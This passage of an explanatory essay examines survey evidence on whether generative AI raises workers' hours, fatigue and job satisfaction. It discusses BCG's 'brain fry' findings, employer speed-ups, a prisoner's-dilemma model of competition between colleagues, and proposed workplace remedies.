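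One possible reply is that their managers didn't know how much time AI saved. In the EU countries, 65% of respondents used generative AI, but only 19% said their organisation had adopted it. An employer that learns about the savings can raise its targets. In Lazer and colleagues' American survey, higher expectations were much more common where almost everyone used AI, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. Workers can also take on more work without anyone expecting it, as employees did in the Berkeley study.

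### Mental fatigue and job satisfaction

BCG's best-known evidence of strain comes from a survey of 1,488 full-time American workers at large companies. The researchers used the term "AI brain fry" for mental fatigue from using or supervising AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. Of those who used AI at work, 14% said they had experienced it. Some described a mental fog or a buzzing feeling and had to step away from their computers.

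Supervising AI was the most tiring part of using it. According to Rogelberg, workers whose AI tools needed close oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. People using up to three tools reported higher productivity, but those using four or more reported a drop. Among workers with brain fry, 34% intended to leave their employer, compared with 25% of those without it.

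The same study also found that workers who used AI to cut down on routine tasks had burnout scores 15% lower than those who did not. BCG's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* describes AI as both a possible cause of mental exhaustion and a way to avoid emotional exhaustion. Ruth could feel less worn down by her job and still have a headache after checking twenty AI drafts.

BCG ran the survey in January 2026, according to Search Engine Journal, and asked each person only once. The survey therefore can't show whether people became more tired after they started supervising AI. Demanding jobs may involve both more AI oversight and more fatigue, and the brain fry question relied on respondents' own judgment of the cause. Julie Bedard, one of the researchers, called the findings an early warning and not a reason to stop using AI.

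The June survey makes the fourth premise harder to defend. Among 9,923 regular AI users, 67% said AI had increased their job satisfaction and 41% said it had increased their cognitive load, the mental effort their work required. BCG calls this combination the "joy paradox". Based on these percentages alone, the share of users who reported both effects could be anywhere from 8% to 41%.

| Regular AI users | Higher job satisfaction | Higher cognitive load |
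|---|---|---|
| Frontline employees | 57% | 37% |
| Managers | 65% | 37% |
| Leaders | 77% | 48% |
| All | 67% | 41% |

Leaders were the most likely to report both higher cognitive load and more enjoyment. Their higher cognitive load may come from work they find interesting, or they may enjoy AI more because they have more control over how they use it. BCG's slides call the 41% a rise in "mental strain", but people can enjoy concentrating hard, as a chess player may.

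BCG also compared new users with experienced ones. Among people who had used AI regularly for less than six months, those with a higher cognitive load were 43 percentage points more likely to enjoy their work. The difference was only 21 points among people who had used it for more than a year. That fits the Berkeley researchers' warning that the excitement wears off. Even among experienced users, though, a higher cognitive load went with more enjoyment, not less. (The survey covers only regular users, so it leaves out anyone who found AI so tiring that they gave it up.)

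The fall in burnout risk that ActivTrak reported doesn't settle whether AI tires people, because that measure is based on hours. Together, the surveys suggest that AI tires some people, particularly those who supervise it closely, but they do not support the claim that it strains most users.

### Three workers who might want to stop

A trap is easy to enter and hard to leave, and it leaves people worse off. Whether extra work is a trap in this sense depends largely on why someone does it.

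The programmer Simon Willison took on more work by choice. After reading about the Berkeley study, he wrote that it matched his own experience that the productivity boost from AI "is exhausting" (Willison, 2026). "Trap" is too strong a word when someone can stop working without losing pay or status, but stopping may still be hard. Ye told Counts that people at the company described momentum and new abilities while they were prompting, but felt busier and more stretched when they looked back on their work as a whole. Someone can enjoy working each evening and still regret, a month later, having worked them all. That is closer to a bad habit than a trap, at least until the employer starts treating the extra effort as normal performance, which Ye warns can happen gradually.

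Other workers now face higher targets. One software professional told de Souza Santos and colleagues that managers now assumed everything could go much faster, "so they're giving me more work to do in less time". More than half of the 2,000 workers surveyed by the software company WalkMe said AI had led their manager or team to expect more output in the same time, CIO Dive reported.

A higher target makes work harder if it demands more than the time saved allows. In the earlier example, AI cuts the time Ruth needs for each claim file from 60 minutes to 40, so she can finish six files a day instead of four in the same four hours. If her manager has read that AI doubles productivity and asks for eight, she needs 5 hours 20 minutes. She can refuse only by risking her job or finding another one.

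"Trap" fits the target of eight files fairly well, especially if the employer asked for more once Ruth revealed how fast she could work. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*, and it gives workers a reason to hide what they can do. "Speed-up", an old term for raising the pace of work without raising pay, is more precise because it makes clear that the employer chose the target and can lower it.

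Competition between colleagues is the clearest case. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *In the workforce, AI is having the opposite effect* (2026) reports that employees at the company the Berkeley researchers studied saw one another doing more and felt pressure to do more too, even when no one explicitly asked them to. Fear of losing a job can add to the pressure. The Boston Fed's *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* found that this fear grew between 2024 and 2025 in nearly all industries, education levels and age groups.

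Imagine that Ruth and a colleague are competing for one promotion, worth 10 points to either of them. Using AI to take on extra claims costs 3 points in effort. If both do the same amount of work, each has an even chance. If only one does extra, that person gets the promotion. Ruth's expected results are:

| | Colleague works as usual | Colleague does extra |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth works as usual | 5 | 0 |
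| Ruth does extra | 7 | 2 |

Whatever her colleague does, Ruth is better off doing extra, and the same is true for her colleague. So both do extra and get 2 points each, although they would have had 5 each if neither had. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, and it is a trap because neither can escape by stopping alone, however self-disciplined they are.

The result depends on the numbers. If the extra work took away more than 5 points, neither would do it. If the company shared the gains by giving each of them 4 points for the extra claims, both would end up with 6, more than they had before.

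### Pay, service and more interesting work

Critics of the trap argument can point out that living standards have usually improved through rising output. A worker who settles six claims instead of four may earn more, customers may get faster answers, and the work may become more interesting.

There is some evidence that workers earn more. In the American time diaries, Jiang and colleagues found that both wages and hours rose with an occupation's exposure to AI. But hours rose most where a few employers dominated local hiring, leaving workers with little bargaining power, and where companies competed hard for customers. Companies facing such competition pass most of the gains on to consumers as lower prices or better service, so the people doing the extra work may not benefit.

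Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use its Claude models, reports few layoffs but reduced hiring. Ranganathan and Ye likewise found employees taking on work that might once have justified hiring someone. A company that hires fewer people saves money on salaries, and it can choose whether to share any of the savings with the employees who cover the work.

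The evidence on interesting work is mixed. BCG's figures on job satisfaction are encouraging, but Suh and Oh found that AI increased the share of time spent on fulfilling tasks in some occupations and reduced it in others. In their survey, workers who saved 10% of their time reported a gain in satisfaction about 0.39 points larger, on a scale from −5 to +5, than those who saved none. A 10% rise in output went with a gain of only 0.07 points. The workers seem to have valued the breaks more than the extra output.

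A software developer who commented on Newport's article said that AI had made the job much easier and that tasks that once took a week now took an hour. But constantly switching between agents and code was somewhat stressful, and the developer still worked roughly the same hours because the employer expected it. For this person, the first premise is plainly true and the fourth is only partly true.

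### Proposed remedies

Ranganathan and Ye recommend that companies develop an "AI practice", a set of norms for when to use AI and when to stop. Before making a major decision, for example, a team would pause to hear one counterargument and link the choice to one of the organisation's goals. Teams would also hold non-urgent updates until a natural break, protect time for concentration and set aside time to talk to one another. These ideas respond to the interruptions and lost breaks the researchers observed, but the researchers have not published a test of the ideas.

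Bedard told Rogelberg that companies too often add AI to people's existing responsibilities instead of redesigning roles and training staff to plan and set priorities. BCG's brain fry study found that mental fatigue was lower among workers whose managers answered questions about AI, and 12% higher among those who thought their employer expected AI to help them get more done.

The June survey found a similar pattern. At companies that had redesigned their processes or built new products with AI, 68% of respondents reported higher job satisfaction, compared with 48% at companies that had only handed out tools. Neither survey shows that the remedies caused the difference. Well-run companies may be better at both redesigning work and treating people well, and employees who like their jobs may rate their managers more favorably. BCG also sells advice on such redesigns.

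Two-thirds of frontline AI users told BCG they received little or no guidance on saved time. Clearer guidance might help, but that depends on what it says. BCG warns in its press release that without proper transformation "time saved leaks out of the organization", and it advises chief executives to track that time and reinvest it. Some of the time that leaks out may be the leisure that Korean workers valued. An employer that recovers all of it would make the second premise true, even if the new work is more strategic.

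None of these measures would free Ruth and her colleague from competing for a promotion. To do that, the employer would have to reward something other than the number of claims, or everyone would have to accept a common limit, such as a maximum caseload or a shorter week. The four-day-week trials give some support to common limits, but they did not test whether a shorter week protects people from rising expectations about AI.
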